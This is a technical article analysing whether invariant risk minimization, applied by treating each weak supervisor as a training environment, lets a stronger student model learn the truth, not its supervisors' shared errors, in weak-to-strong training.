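# Treating Different Weak Supervisors as Training Environments for Invariance Learning

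## Weak supervisors, training environments and invariant risk minimization

Weak-to-strong training means training a capable machine learning model, the student, on labels from a less capable source, the weak supervisor. The supervisor can be a person or a smaller model, and its labels are sometimes wrong. Developers often have several weak supervisors that make different errors. For example, one rater may favor long answers while another trusts any answer with a citation. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which comes from a separate line of research, is a method for training on data from several sources, called environments. It favors patterns that hold in every environment.

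A natural way to combine weak supervision with IRM is to treat each supervisor as an environment, so that the student keeps what holds across supervisors and drops what is peculiar to one. The hope is that what remains is the truth, but this needs scrutiny because IRM was designed for environments with different inputs, whereas several supervisors can label exactly the same inputs.

### Learning from labels that are sometimes wrong

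*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gave the problem its present form. Developers steer language models largely by rewarding outputs that human raters like, which works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad. But a model far more capable than its raters might write a million lines of intricate code that no rater could judge. The OpenAI team had no such model to experiment on, so they studied an analogy in which a small model replaces the human rater and a large model replaces the superhuman one.

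They start by finetuning a small pretrained model on correct labels (finetuning is a further, shorter round of training on one task) and have it label fresh examples. They then finetune a large pretrained model, the student, on those weak labels. For comparison they also finetune a separate copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it can do the task at all. The score is the performance gap recovered,

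$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}},$$

where each entry is a model's performance against the correct labels. If the supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, PGR is 0.5. The correct labels serve for building the supervisor and for scoring; the student never trains on them.

A student may outperform its supervisor because pretraining has already given it much of the relevant knowledge. A model that can write complicated code probably also represents whether the code does what the user wanted, and the weak labels need only bring that out. But the training objective rewards the student for reproducing the labels, including their mistakes. Burns and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, a student that fits its weak labels should imitate the supervisor perfectly and end with a PGR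 of zero.

A supervisor's systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones because they give the student a simple pattern to copy. If a rater marks up every long answer, for example, the student may learn to prefer long answers along with the task. Burns and colleagues call this a particularly difficult debiasing problem, since nobody knows the bias in advance. In the experiments, the students mostly outperformed their supervisors but also copied some of their errors.

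One supervisor's labels offer little help in finding that supervisor's errors. A second supervisor with different failings helps the developer, because wherever the two sets of labels disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Having several supervisors is fairly common. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) list models of different sizes, heuristic rules, language models acting as judges and human experts as sources that may all label at once. They describe existing methods as combining these sources, weighting them or routing examples between them, typically with weights set by hand or by rule of thumb.

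### Environments, and the cow on the beach

IRM also starts from the problem of a model learning the wrong rule from its data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) opens with the task of telling cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. A neural network trained on these pictures fails on easy images of cows on sandy beaches because it has learned a simple rule that fits its training data, labeling green scenes as cows and beige ones as camels. The background is a spurious feature, an input feature whose relation to the label changes from one data source to another. The network should use the animal's shape instead.

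Now suppose the pictures come from two countries. In one, 80% of the cows stand on grass, and in the other 90% do. Each country is an environment, meaning one of several data sources that share a task but differ in distribution. The link between "cow" and "green" is strong in both countries, but its strength differs, which shows that it is spurious. Shuffling the two collections together, as is routinely done, hides this difference. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of the MNIST set of handwritten digits, whose makers mixed digits from different writers, collected under different conditions, so that training and test data would look alike.

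Standard practice is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which minimizes the average training loss over the pooled data. Write $X^e$ and $Y^e$ for the inputs and labels in environment $e$, and $R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)]$ for the expected loss of a predictor $f$ there. With equal amounts of data from each of $m$ environments, ERM solves

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{e=1}^{m} R^e(f).$$

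IRM splits the predictor in two. A representation $\Phi$ turns the input into features, and a final predictor $w$ (the "classifier" of the original paper) turns the features into an answer. The training problem becomes

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \; \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

The sum is the ERM objective, up to a constant factor. The constraint is new. It requires that, for fixed features, the same $w$ can be optimal for the first country alone and for the second alone. A representation that satisfies this constraint is called invariant.

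For squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, the best final predictor is the average label given the features. The constraint therefore has an equivalent form that is easier to check:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

for every pair of environments and every feature value $h$ that occurs in both. Equal features must mean equal average labels, wherever the data came from.

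Suppose cows are coded as $+1$ and camels as $-1$, each country supplies equal numbers of both, and the background matches the animal (cow on green, camel on beige) in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% from the other. The average label of a green picture is then $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ in the first country and $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ in the second, so color alone is not an invariant representation. Now suppose a rough shape detector identifies the animal correctly in 75% of the pictures in both countries. The average label of the pictures it labels as cows is $0.5$ in each, so the detector's output is an invariant representation.

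ERM would still use color if it could use only one of the two features. The best color rule on the pooled data predicts $0.7$ for green and $-0.7$ for beige, with an average squared error of 0.51. The best shape rule predicts $\pm 0.5$ and has an error of 0.75. In a third country where only 10% of the backgrounds match, the color rule would be wrong 90% of the time and the shape rule 25% of the time.

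Invariance alone is not enough. A representation that maps every picture to the same value is useless, but it also satisfies the condition here because half the pictures in both countries show cows. The loss term is there to rule out such solutions.

### The penalty that IRMv1 uses

The constraint is awkward to train with, because checking it means solving a separate optimization problem for each environment every time $\Phi$ changes. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose a practical version, IRMv1, which they reach in three moves. They replace the hard constraint with a penalty on its violation. They fix the final predictor at the number $w = 1$, which they justify by noting that rescaling or otherwise transforming $w$ can always be undone inside $\Phi$, so that $\Phi$ becomes the whole predictor. And they measure the violation by a derivative: if $w = 1$ is the best multiplier in environment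 $e$, then nudging it up or down does not lower the loss there, and the derivative of the loss with respect to $w$ is zero. The result is

$$\min_\Phi \; \sum_e \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big),$$

where $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much invariance counts against training loss. With $\lambda = 0$ this is ERM.

For squared error, the derivative at $w = 1$ is $2\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(\Phi - Y)]$. For the color rule, which predicts $\pm 0.7$, this is $2(0.49 - 0.42) = 0.14$ in the first country and $2(0.49 - 0.56) = -0.14$ in the second. Relying less on color would therefore reduce the loss in the first country, and relying more on it would reduce the loss in the second. The two derivatives cancel in the pooled data, which is why ERM settles on $\pm 0.7$. IRMv1 squares each derivative before summing, so they cannot cancel, and the color rule's penalty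 is $0.0196$ per country. The shape rule's derivative is zero in both countries, so it has no penalty. At $\lambda = 20$, the color rule's total is about 1.80 (1.02 in loss and 0.78 in penalty) and the shape rule's is 1.50, so IRMv1 selects the shape rule instead of the color rule.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" proves that a linear model that is invariant across enough sufficiently diverse training environments is also invariant in new ones. It leaves the nonlinear case open. The penalty is also non-convex, so the result of training can depend on the initial parameters.

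### One environment per supervisor

This formalism does not determine what should count as an environment. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, calls this the key modeling choice and says that an invariance objective is natural if the environments change nuisance correlations while preserving a causal rule. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text, builds such environments by varying the strength of the spurious correlations across training sets. The proposal here takes a developer's weak supervisors as they are, rather than constructing environments, and lets $e$ denote the supervisor who gave the label.

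The nearest published statement of this idea is in *Against All Likelihood* by Lopez-Paz (2026), one of the inventors of IRM. He argues that stability across independent sources marks a claim as true, and that frequency within one source is a poor substitute. A language model trained on a corpus that repeats "The capital of France is Berlin" often enough will likely say so too. A reader who also consults newspapers, teachers and encyclopedias finds that they all contradict the claim, and rightly dismisses it.

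As a practical method, Lopez-Paz suggests having a language model answer a question from several perspectives at inference time, then using a further prompt to extract what the answers share. The developer may then finetune the model on the result. In a footnote, he adds that the environments could also be different models. One reason to use different models is that asking one model in several ways can reveal the effect of the framing but not an error that runs through its whole training corpus. This proposal is close to using supervisors as environments, but it is a sketch without an experiment, and Lopez-Paz concedes that the evidence that IRM improves on ERM was limited.

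To state the proposal exactly, let $t(x)$ be the truth, meaning the correct label or score of input $x$, which the student never sees. Supervisor $e$ gives labels whose mean is

$$g_e(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid X^e = x] = t(x) + b_e(x),$$

where $b_e(x)$ is the supervisor's error on that input. For yes-or-no labels coded 1 and 0, $g_e(x)$ is the probability that supervisor $e$ says yes. Li and Cai use the same decomposition in other letters, and they do not assume that the errors average to zero or that different supervisors err independently. Neither assumption would be safe for real raters. When all supervisors label inputs from the same distribution (the case of common inputs), the invariance condition reads

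$$\mathbb{E}[\,t(X) + b_e(X) \mid \Phi(X) = h\,] \ \text{ is the same for every supervisor } e.$$

In an invented example, two supervisors score the same four answers. Supervisor 1 adds two points to any long answer, and supervisor 2 adds one point to any answer with a citation.

| Answer | Length | Citation | Truth $t$ | Supervisor 1, $g_1$ | Supervisor 2, $g_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | short | no | 3 | 3 | 3 |
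| B | long | yes | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| C | short | yes | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| D | long | no | 7 | 9 | 7 |

With the two countries, the pictures differ and the labeling does not. A cow on a beach would get the label "cow" in either country; it just turns up more often in one of them. In the table every row belongs to both environments, and the label depends on who is scoring. Nothing about the inputs distinguishes supervisor 1's data from supervisor 2's, so all the variation that IRM could exploit has to come from the errors. (IRM's own theory assumes that the mean label stays fixed given its causes, which a change of labeler can break.)

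The analogy still has some appeal. Length is an error feature, an input feature that predicts where a supervisor's label differs from the truth, and in this table it behaves much like the green background. Long answers average 7 points from supervisor 1 and 5.5 from supervisor 2, so a representation built on length alone fails the invariance condition, as it should. Unfortunately, the true score fails it too. The two answers worth 3 points average 4 from supervisor 1 and 3.5 from supervisor 2.

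### The state of the evidence

No published experiment appears to have applied an invariance penalty across the weak supervisors of a stronger student, so the evidence for or against the proposal is indirect and comes from related studies. *EnsemW2S* (2025) uses several weak models to supervise a strong one, but it merges them into an ensemble and trains the student on the combined labels. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies spurious features that arise when groups are under-represented in the data of a single weak teacher. Its remedy is to retrain the student on the examples where it is most confident. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026) applies IRM's idea to distillation, the training of a student on a teacher model's outputs. It splits a teacher's prediction on one example into a part that stays constant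 across counterfactual environments and a part that varies with them, but it uses the same teacher in every environment.

IRM penalties have had mixed results in related settings. *RMBRec* (2026), on recommender systems, treats different kinds of user behavior as environments, and all three IRM-style penalties it tests substantially outperform the same model without one. This is perhaps the closest setting to the proposal, since each kind of behavior is a different noisy signal of what a user wants, but it has no weak supervisor training a stronger student. *ShiftKD* (2023) added an IRM penalty to distillation under a shift in the data and found no substantial gain on a colored version of MNIST. Training the teacher with IRM instead of ERM made little difference on OfficeHome, another image benchmark, where students averaged 64.91% accuracy with an IRM-trained teacher and 64.75% with an ERM-trained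 one.

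## Theory: what changes when environments share inputs and differ in labels

### The kind of change IRM's theory permits

IRM's theory covers only certain differences between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues describe the data with a system of equations, one per variable, in which each variable depends on its direct causes and some noise. A new environment arises when something alters one or more of these equations. Their Definition 7 accepts an alteration as valid on three conditions. No variable may end up among its own causes, the variance of the label given its causes must stay within a finite range, and

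$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \mathrm{Pa}(Y)] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \mathrm{Pa}(Y)],$$

where $\mathrm{Pa}(Y)$ stands for the direct causes of the label. So the inputs may change freely and the label may become noisier, but the same causes must go on producing the same average label.

Replacing one supervisor with another changes the equation that generates the label. Definition 7 permits this if the two supervisors give the same scores on average and differ only in how much their scores vary. With yes-or-no labels, it doesn't permit a difference in noise either, because the noise changes the average. A supervisor who flips 10% of answers at random says yes to a correct item 90% of the time, while one who flips 30% says yes 70% of the time, so the average label differs even though neither supervisor is biased toward either answer.

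Systematic errors raise a further difficulty because a supervisor's bias directly affects its labels. Length causes a rater who favors longer responses to add points, whereas a green background does not cause an annotator to write "cow". According to Arjovsky and colleagues, a predictor is invariant across all valid environments exactly when it predicts from the direct causes of the label. For a biased supervisor, those causes include the bias, so the causal argument for IRM doesn't carry over to this setting. Any support for the proposal must come from the statistics of the labels.

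The original paper comes close to discussing this case in its closing dialogue between two fictional graduate students, Eric and Irma. Eric argues that most supervised learning predicts human annotations from inputs, and that data collectors often use several annotators to make the labels nearly deterministic. He says that if annotation is nearly deterministic and "shared across environments", the average label given the input is invariant. Irma replies that ERM then has a great chance of succeeding. When each weak supervisor defines an environment, however, the annotation process is not shared. The proposal also depends entirely on the kind of disagreement that Eric wants multiple annotators to cancel out.

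*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang et al., 2020) proves something close to Irma's remark for covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes between environments while $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$ stays fixed. If the model class contains the right function, ERM and IRM both converge to it, and for large model classes they need about the same number of examples. When environments share inputs and differ in labels, the input distribution stays fixed and $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$ changes. The violated assumption therefore looks less damaging, because IRM has no advantage over a well-trained ERM model under covariate shift, whereas a change of labeler at least gives the invariance constraint something to act on.

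Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, use "posterior drift" for environments in which the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ differs, and one of their examples treats each annotator of a sentiment dataset as an environment. They prove that a predictor that sees only the input can do no better, and often does worse, than one that also receives information about the annotator. Suppose that two annotators label the same number of sentences, and that on a fifth of the sentences annotator 1 says "offensive" 90% of the time and annotator 2 only 20%. On those sentences, the best predictor that sees only the input always answers "offensive" and fails to match 45% of the labels, while the best one that also receives the annotator's identity fails to match 15%. If the annotators agree everywhere else, the gap over the whole dataset is 6 percentage points.

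This is not a serious objection here, because the developer wants the student to learn the truth, and a student that had learned it would disagree with every supervisor who makes mistakes. But the same point undercuts IRM's usual measure of success, the worst loss over all environments. In this setting, a student improves on that measure by agreeing more with the supervisor whose labels it fits worst, even if those labels are wrong.

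### Invariance as a condition on disagreements

With common inputs, invariance requires $g_e(X)$ and $g_{e'}(X)$ to have equal averages over the same inputs, those that $\Phi$ maps to $h$. Subtracting one average from the other gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\,g_e(X) - g_{e'}(X) \mid \Phi(X) = h\,] = 0 \quad \text{for every } h \text{ and every pair } e, e'.$$

The supervisors may disagree about individual inputs, but the differences between their labels must average to zero across inputs that share a value of the representation $\Phi(X)$. If the supervisors have labeled the same items, a developer can test this directly by subtracting one set of labels from the other and training a model on $\Phi(X)$ to predict the difference.

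The truth has dropped out of the condition, because $g_e - g_{e'} = b_e - b_{e'}$. Adding the same function to every supervisor's scores, however absurd, would leave the set of invariant representations unchanged. Only the loss term ties the student to the content of the labels. (Whether the true score itself satisfies the condition depends on how the errors relate to it, which the next section takes up.)

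The identity representation, $\Phi(x) = x$, discards nothing and is invariant under covariate shift. With common inputs, it is not invariant if the supervisors' average labels differ on any appreciable share of the inputs, so an invariant representation must then discard information. The constant representation, which was invariant but useless in the cow example, is now invariant only if all supervisors give the same average score overall. Any invariant representation requires this, because averaging the invariance condition over all values $h$ gives $\mathbb{E}[g_e(X)] = \mathbb{E}[g_{e'}(X)]$. Supervisors with different overall averages therefore admit no invariant representation.

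The two supervisors of the four invented answers are in this position. Supervisor 1 averages 6 points and supervisor 2 averages 5.5, so no representation can be invariant, whatever information it contains. The obvious fix is to subtract each supervisor's average first. This is safe only when the supervisors share inputs, because if one had received better answers, the subtraction would remove a real difference in quality. After the subtraction, supervisor 1's score minus supervisor 2's is $-0.5$ for A, $0.5$ for B, $-1.5$ for C and $1.5$ for D. These differences cancel within every group only if all four answers are grouped together, or if A is grouped with B and C with D. The second grouping happens to be the grouping by true score.

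IRMv1 is weaker than this full condition. For squared error, a predictor $\Phi$ has zero penalty when

$$\mathbb{E}[\Phi(X)^2] = \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X)\, g_e(X)] \quad \text{for every } e.$$

The left side is the same for all supervisors, so subtracting two of these equations gives $\mathbb{E}[\Phi(X)\,(g_e(X) - g_{e'}(X))] = 0$. IRMv1 requires only that this one weighted average of the disagreements over all inputs be zero, while the full condition requires the disagreements to average to zero at every value of $\Phi$.

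That gap matters even in the table. One predictor gives A, B, C and D the centered scores $-2.6$, $-1.4$, $2.2$ and $1.8$. These are the centered true scores ($-2, -2, 2, 2$), plus 0.2 for a long answer or minus 0.2 for a short one, and plus 0.4 for an answer with a citation or minus 0.4 for one without. The predictor's IRMv1 penalty is exactly zero for both supervisors, and its squared error, summed over the two, is 0.85, against 1.25 for the truth. Its IRMv1 objective is therefore lower than the truth's at every penalty weight, although it fails the full condition.

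*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella et al., 2021) found the same gap in IRM's original setting. It proves that every fully invariant predictor passes the derivative test, but that some predictors that pass it are not fully invariant. In one example with two binary input features, the constrained version of IRMv1 has a loss of 0.38 in a distant new environment, compared with 0.18 for full IRM and 0.28 for plain ERM.

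One known defect of IRMv1 disappears when environments share inputs. Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace IRMv1's failures to the term $\mathbb{E}[\Phi(X)^2]$, or its counterpart for cross-entropy. In IRM's usual setting, this term varies across environments because the inputs do, so the penalty compares each environment with a different value. Their replacement drops the term and requires only that $\mathbb{E}[\Phi(X)Y]$ be equal across environments. When the inputs are shared, every predictor with zero IRMv1 penalty already meets that requirement.

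### Other quantities to match

IRM is one of several methods that look for something constant across environments, and a developer might reasonably choose another. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) sorts these methods by what they hold fixed. Sharing inputs across environments affects the methods very differently.

| What must match across supervisors | Consequence with common inputs |
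|---|---|
| Distribution of $\Phi(X)$ | Every representation passes |
| Average label given $\Phi(X)$ (IRM) | Disagreements average to zero at each value of $\Phi$ |
| Whole distribution of the label given $\Phi(X)$ | As for IRM, and the scatter must also match |
| Distribution of residuals, $Y - f(X)$ | Average error and overall scatter must match |
| Distribution of $\Phi(X)$ given the label | For yes-or-no labels, as for IRM if all supervisors say yes equally often; otherwise only uninformative representations pass |

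Matching the distribution of $\Phi(X)$ across environments is a standard technique in domain adaptation, where a model trained on one kind of data has to work on another. A common version trains a second network to predict the environment from the features, and trains the representation to make that prediction fail. When the environments share inputs, the second network can do no better than chance, whatever the representation. Arjovsky and colleagues object that the technique may enforce the wrong invariance, for instance when the proportion of cows actually differs between countries. With several supervisors labeling the same inputs, it would enforce no invariance, and the result would be ERM with extra computation.

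Residual matching comes from invariant causal prediction, an older method that looks for input variables that predict the label with the same error distribution in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues reject it because the noise in the label may vary between environments. That objection is stronger for supervisors, since some raters are more careful than others. A careful and a careless rater with identical average judgments satisfy IRM's condition but not residual matching.

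The same problem affects later methods that, as Rosenfeld and colleagues describe them, penalize differences in training loss between environments. A careless supervisor's labels produce a higher loss whatever the student does. If the two supervisors also have different systematic errors, the student can narrow the gap by imitating the careless supervisor more closely.

To justify the last row of the table, suppose that the features of the items labeled yes have the same distribution for both supervisors, and likewise for the items labeled no. Both supervisors label the same inputs, so if one labels 50% of them yes and the other 60%, two different mixtures of the same two distributions must be equal. That is possible only if the two distributions are identical, in which case the features carry no information about the label. If both supervisors label yes equally often, the condition becomes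 IRM's by Bayes' rule. Arjovsky and colleagues' separate objection, that this kind of matching rejects nearly every useful representation when the input distribution changes, does not apply when the inputs are common.

### Overlap and the number of supervisors

The best-known theoretical attack on IRM depends on inputs that differ between environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume that each environment draws a label of $+1$ or $-1$, then generates invariant features, whose relation to the label is fixed, and environmental features, whose relation to it varies. The model's input is some function of both. When that function may be nonlinear, they construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features in the regions where nearly all the training data lie and behaves like ERM everywhere else. Its IRM penalty is almost zero because so few training examples fall outside those regions. But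 in a new environment far from the training ones, nearly every input falls outside them, and if the environmental features' relation to the label has reversed, the predictor is almost always wrong.

Kamath and colleagues point out that this example relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorize them. They also cite an argument that IRM can improve on ERM only if the environments overlap substantially. When supervisors label the same inputs, the overlap is complete, and every value of the representation occurs under every supervisor. The example is therefore not a concern as long as the student meets inputs like those in its training data. It becomes relevant again if the supervisors label only problems they can judge and the developer then uses the student on much harder ones, because the penalty does not constrain the student's behavior on those harder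 problems. This was the situation that motivated Burns and colleagues.

Rosenfeld and colleagues' other main result concerns the number of environments and applies better to this setting. They show that, for linear functions and under mild conditions, IRM recovers the predictor that uses only invariant features if there are more training environments than environmental features. If there are too few environments and they differ in independent ways, some representation that uses environmental features satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower loss than the invariant predictor. IRM then selects the wrong solution even with infinite data and perfect optimization.

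Their proof assumes changing inputs, but the same thing happens with supervisors. Suppose half of all answers are long and half have a citation, and that the two properties are independent of each other and of quality. Supervisor 1 adds a point to the true score $t$ for long answers, and supervisor 2 adds a point for cited ones. Let $k$ be the number of these properties an answer has. Both supervisors add nothing at $k = 0$ and one point at $k = 2$. At $k = 1$, half of the answers are long and the other half are cited, so each supervisor adds half a point on average. The average label given $t$ and $k$ is therefore $t + k/2$ for both supervisors.

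So a representation made up of the true score and $k$ satisfies the full invariance condition as well as the derivative test. It also fits the labels better than the true score alone. Ignoring random scatter, the predictor $t + k/2$ has an average squared error of 0.125 on each supervisor's labels, compared with 0.25 for $t + 0.5$, the best predictor that uses only the true score. IRM would therefore choose $t + k/2$ and teach the student to reward both length and citations, at half strength. Adding a third supervisor who gives every answer an extra half point would reveal that this representation is not invariant, because that supervisor's labels average $t + 0.5$ at every value of $k$.

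### Theorem 9 and its diversity condition

The main guarantee for IRM in the original paper is Theorem 9, and at first sight it is more hospitable to supervisors than Definition 7. It doesn't require a causal graph. It assumes that the label has the form

$$Y^e = \gamma \cdot Z_1^e + \varepsilon^e, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^e] = 0, \qquad \varepsilon^e \text{ independent of } Z_1^e,$$

and that the input is a linear mixture of two groups of features, $X^e = S(Z_1^e, Z_2^e)$, from which a linear map can recover $Z_1^e$. The theorem allows $Z_2^e$ to have any correlation with $\varepsilon^e$.

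To apply this to supervisors, let $Z_1$ be the truth features, which determine the true score through $t = \gamma \cdot Z_1$, and let $Z_2$ be the error features, such as length. The term $\varepsilon^e$ then contains the supervisor's systematic error $b_e$ and any random slips. A rater who overvalues length fits the assumptions if length is unrelated to the truth features and the developer has subtracted the rater's average error. If longer answers tend to be better, this rater violates the assumptions. A rater who is harsher on good answers than on bad ones also violates them, because that error depends on the truth.

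The theorem also needs the environments to be diverse. Let $d$ be the number of input features and $r$ the rank of the representation, which is the number of independent features it keeps. Write $\Sigma^e = \mathbb{E}[X^e X^{e\top}]$ for the matrix of average products of the inputs. Assumption 8 asks for more than $d - r + d/r$ environments and requires that, for every nonzero vector $u$, the vectors

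$$\Sigma^e u - \mathbb{E}[X^e \varepsilon^e], \qquad e = 1, 2, \ldots$$

span more than $d - r$ dimensions. The purpose of this becomes clear in the proof. There, $u$ is the difference between the weights of the learned predictor and the correct ones. If $\Phi$ is invariant across the training environments, it must map all of these vectors to zero, but a representation of rank $r$ can do that to only $d - r$ dimensions. If the vectors span more, $u$ cannot be nonzero, and the learned predictor is correct.

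With common inputs, this condition fails in the case that matters most. Let the features be unmixed ($S$ is the identity), with $c$ truth features and $q$ error features, so that $d = c + q$. The natural goal is a representation of rank $r = c$ that keeps the truth features and drops the rest. All supervisors share one matrix $\Sigma$, which is invertible if no feature is redundant. Because $\varepsilon^e$ is independent of the truth features and has mean zero,

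$$\mathbb{E}[X \varepsilon^e] = (0, v_e), \qquad v_e = \mathbb{E}[Z_2 \varepsilon^e].$$

Supervisor $e$'s error vector, $v_e$, has one entry per error feature, measuring how strongly the supervisor's error is associated with that feature.

Because $\Sigma$ is invertible, we can choose $u$ so that $\Sigma u$ has no truth component, i.e. $\Sigma u = (0, z)$ for some nonzero $z$. The vectors in Assumption 8 then become $(0, z - v_e)$. They all have zeros in the $c$ truth positions, so they span at most $q$ dimensions, but the assumption requires more than $d - r = q$. With one truth feature and two error features, the assumption requires three dimensions and the vectors span at most two, however many supervisors there are. Mixing the features with an invertible $S$ doesn't help, since the same argument holds after multiplying by $S$.

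Theorem 10 of Arjovsky and colleagues shows that Assumption 8 almost always holds: for any fixed values of $\mathbb{E}[X^e \varepsilon^e]$, the collections of matrices $\Sigma^e$ that violate it have measure zero. But this result relies on the matrices varying separately across environments. When environments share inputs, these matrices are all equal, and collections of equal matrices also have measure zero, so the theorem does not establish that the assumption holds for them.

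### A direct argument for common inputs

Assumption 8 is sufficient for the conclusion of Theorem 9, and its failure does not show that the conclusion is false. A short calculation gives a guarantee for common inputs without it. For a linear representation $\Phi X$ with final weights $w$, the weights are optimal for supervisor $e$ under squared error when

$$\Phi\big(\Sigma \Phi^\top w - \mathbb{E}[X Y^e]\big) = 0.$$

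The only part that depends on the supervisor is $\mathbb{E}[X Y^e]$. The truth contributes equally to it for all supervisors, and the rest is $(0, v_e)$. Subtracting the equation for $e'$ from the equation for $e$ therefore leaves

$$\Phi\,(0,\; v_e - v_{e'}) = 0.$$

Each pair of supervisors thus gives a combination of error features that the representation must ignore. If there are $q + 1$ supervisors and their error vectors are affinely independent, then the $q$ differences between the first vector and each of the others are linearly independent. These differences span the whole space of error features, so $\Phi$ must ignore every error feature. In place of Theorem 9's assumption that the errors are independent of the truth features, this argument needs only that $\mathbb{E}[Z_1 \varepsilon^e]$ is the same for every supervisor.

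It also explains why, with common inputs, the diversity condition in Theorem 9 (Assumption 8) is satisfied only for ranks at which no invariant representation exists. The condition can hold for representations of rank greater than $c$, but these would have to keep some combination of error features, which $q + 1$ supervisors of this kind rule out.

The requirement of $q + 1$ supervisors matches Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold. With $m \le q$ supervisors whose error vectors are affinely independent, a linear representation can keep as many as $q + 1 - m$ combinations of error features, the same number as in their theorem. Huh and Baidya derive the threshold for their own method by nearly the same subtraction. When the supervisors share inputs, any predictor with zero IRMv1 penalty satisfies Huh and Baidya's constraint, so the weaker derivative test is also enough in the linear case with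 $q + 1$ suitable supervisors.

The four-answer table has two error features, so it needs three supervisors, but it has only two. After centering, and with each feature coded $+1$ or $-1$, the error vectors are $(1, 0)$ for supervisor 1 and $(0, 0.5)$ for supervisor 2. Their difference is $(1, -0.5)$. The weights $0.2$ on length and $0.4$ on citation are orthogonal to it, which is why the contaminated predictor incurred no penalty earlier. A third supervisor with no systematic error would add the difference $(1, 0)$, and only zero weights are orthogonal to both differences.

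The hard part for a developer is that nobody knows $q$. Three supervisors can eliminate at most two independent combinations of error features, and human raters or language-model judges may well respond to many more. The count applies to error vectors rather than to people or models, so a supervisor whose error vector is a weighted average of the others' adds no constraint, however many labels it provides. One example is a model trained to reproduce the average of two existing raters' scores. Even independent vectors may differ too little to be useful, because with finite data the sampling noise in the labels can hide a small difference. In this respect, a few supervisors with very different habits are more useful than many similar ones.

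## Theory: whether the truth is what stays the same across supervisors

The main reason to expect the truth to be invariant is that all the supervisors judge the same answers. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who reads it, so it can influence every supervisor's label. The supervisors' mistakes have separate causes. One rater gives up halfway through long proofs, another trusts anything in formal notation, and a small language model acting as judge may be poor at the subject. If these causes are unrelated, a pattern in all the supervisors' labels is more likely to come from the proofs than from the supervisors.

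The notation seems to support this, since in $g_e(x) = t(x) + b_e(x)$ only the error carries the subscript $e$. But IRM compares the supervisors' average labels given the representation, never $t$ itself. If the representation is the true score, those averages are

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid t(X) = \tau] = \tau + \mathbb{E}[\,b_e(X) \mid t(X) = \tau\,].$$

So the truth is an invariant representation exactly when all supervisors make the same average error at every level of true quality $\tau$. This condition depends on whether the average errors are equal, not on how large they are.

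### Causal graphs of supervisor error

The first example of Arjovsky and colleagues has two input features, one of which causes the label while the other is an effect of it:

$$X_1 \to Y \to X_2.$$

Here $X_1$ is random with variance $\sigma^2$, the label $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of the same variance, and $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. The variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 in the first training environment and 20 in the second. The best prediction from $X_1$ alone is $X_1$ itself in both environments. The best prediction from both features gives $X_2$ a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, which is 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, so $X_2$ is spurious. Colored MNIST, their image task, has the same structure. The digit determines a yes-or-no label and the label determines whether the digit is red or green, with random flips at both steps.

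Changing an effect does not change its cause. Arjovsky and colleagues consider an environment that sets $X_2$, an effect of the label, to a million for every example. The labels stay the same, but a predictor that gives $X_2$ any weight makes very large errors.

By the same rules, the graph for a rater who adds two points to every long answer is

$$\text{truth} \to Y \leftarrow \text{length}.$$

Length is now a cause of the label. Suppose someone pads every short answer with filler. The true scores don't change, but the rater's scores for those answers rise by two points. A student that copied the rater's rule still predicts the rater's scores exactly, while a student that learned the truth predicts two points too low on every answer. The copied rule is therefore better by IRM's worst-case standard, which covers changes like this. Under IRM's theory, then, the causal predictor is $g_e$ itself,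 including its error.

When supervisors label the same inputs, no input feature can be an effect of a supervisor's label, because replacing the supervisor would then change the inputs. In the closing dialogue of Arjovsky and colleagues, Irma mentions a task in which the input is an X-ray and the label is the result of a biopsy on the same patient. The X-ray doesn't cause the biopsy result, and she expects the search for invariance to help in such cases. A radiologist's reading of the X-ray is different because the tumor affects the image and the image affects the reading, so anything in the image that misleads the radiologist is a cause of the reading.

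It also helps to add the environment $e$ to the graphs, with an arrow to whatever it changes:

$$\text{digit} \to Y \to \text{color} \leftarrow e \qquad\qquad \text{truth} \to Y \leftarrow \text{length}, \quad e \to Y.$$

In Colored MNIST, the environment changes how color depends on the label. When each supervisor is an environment, switching supervisors changes how the label depends on everything else, including the truth, so such environments generally fail Definition 7.

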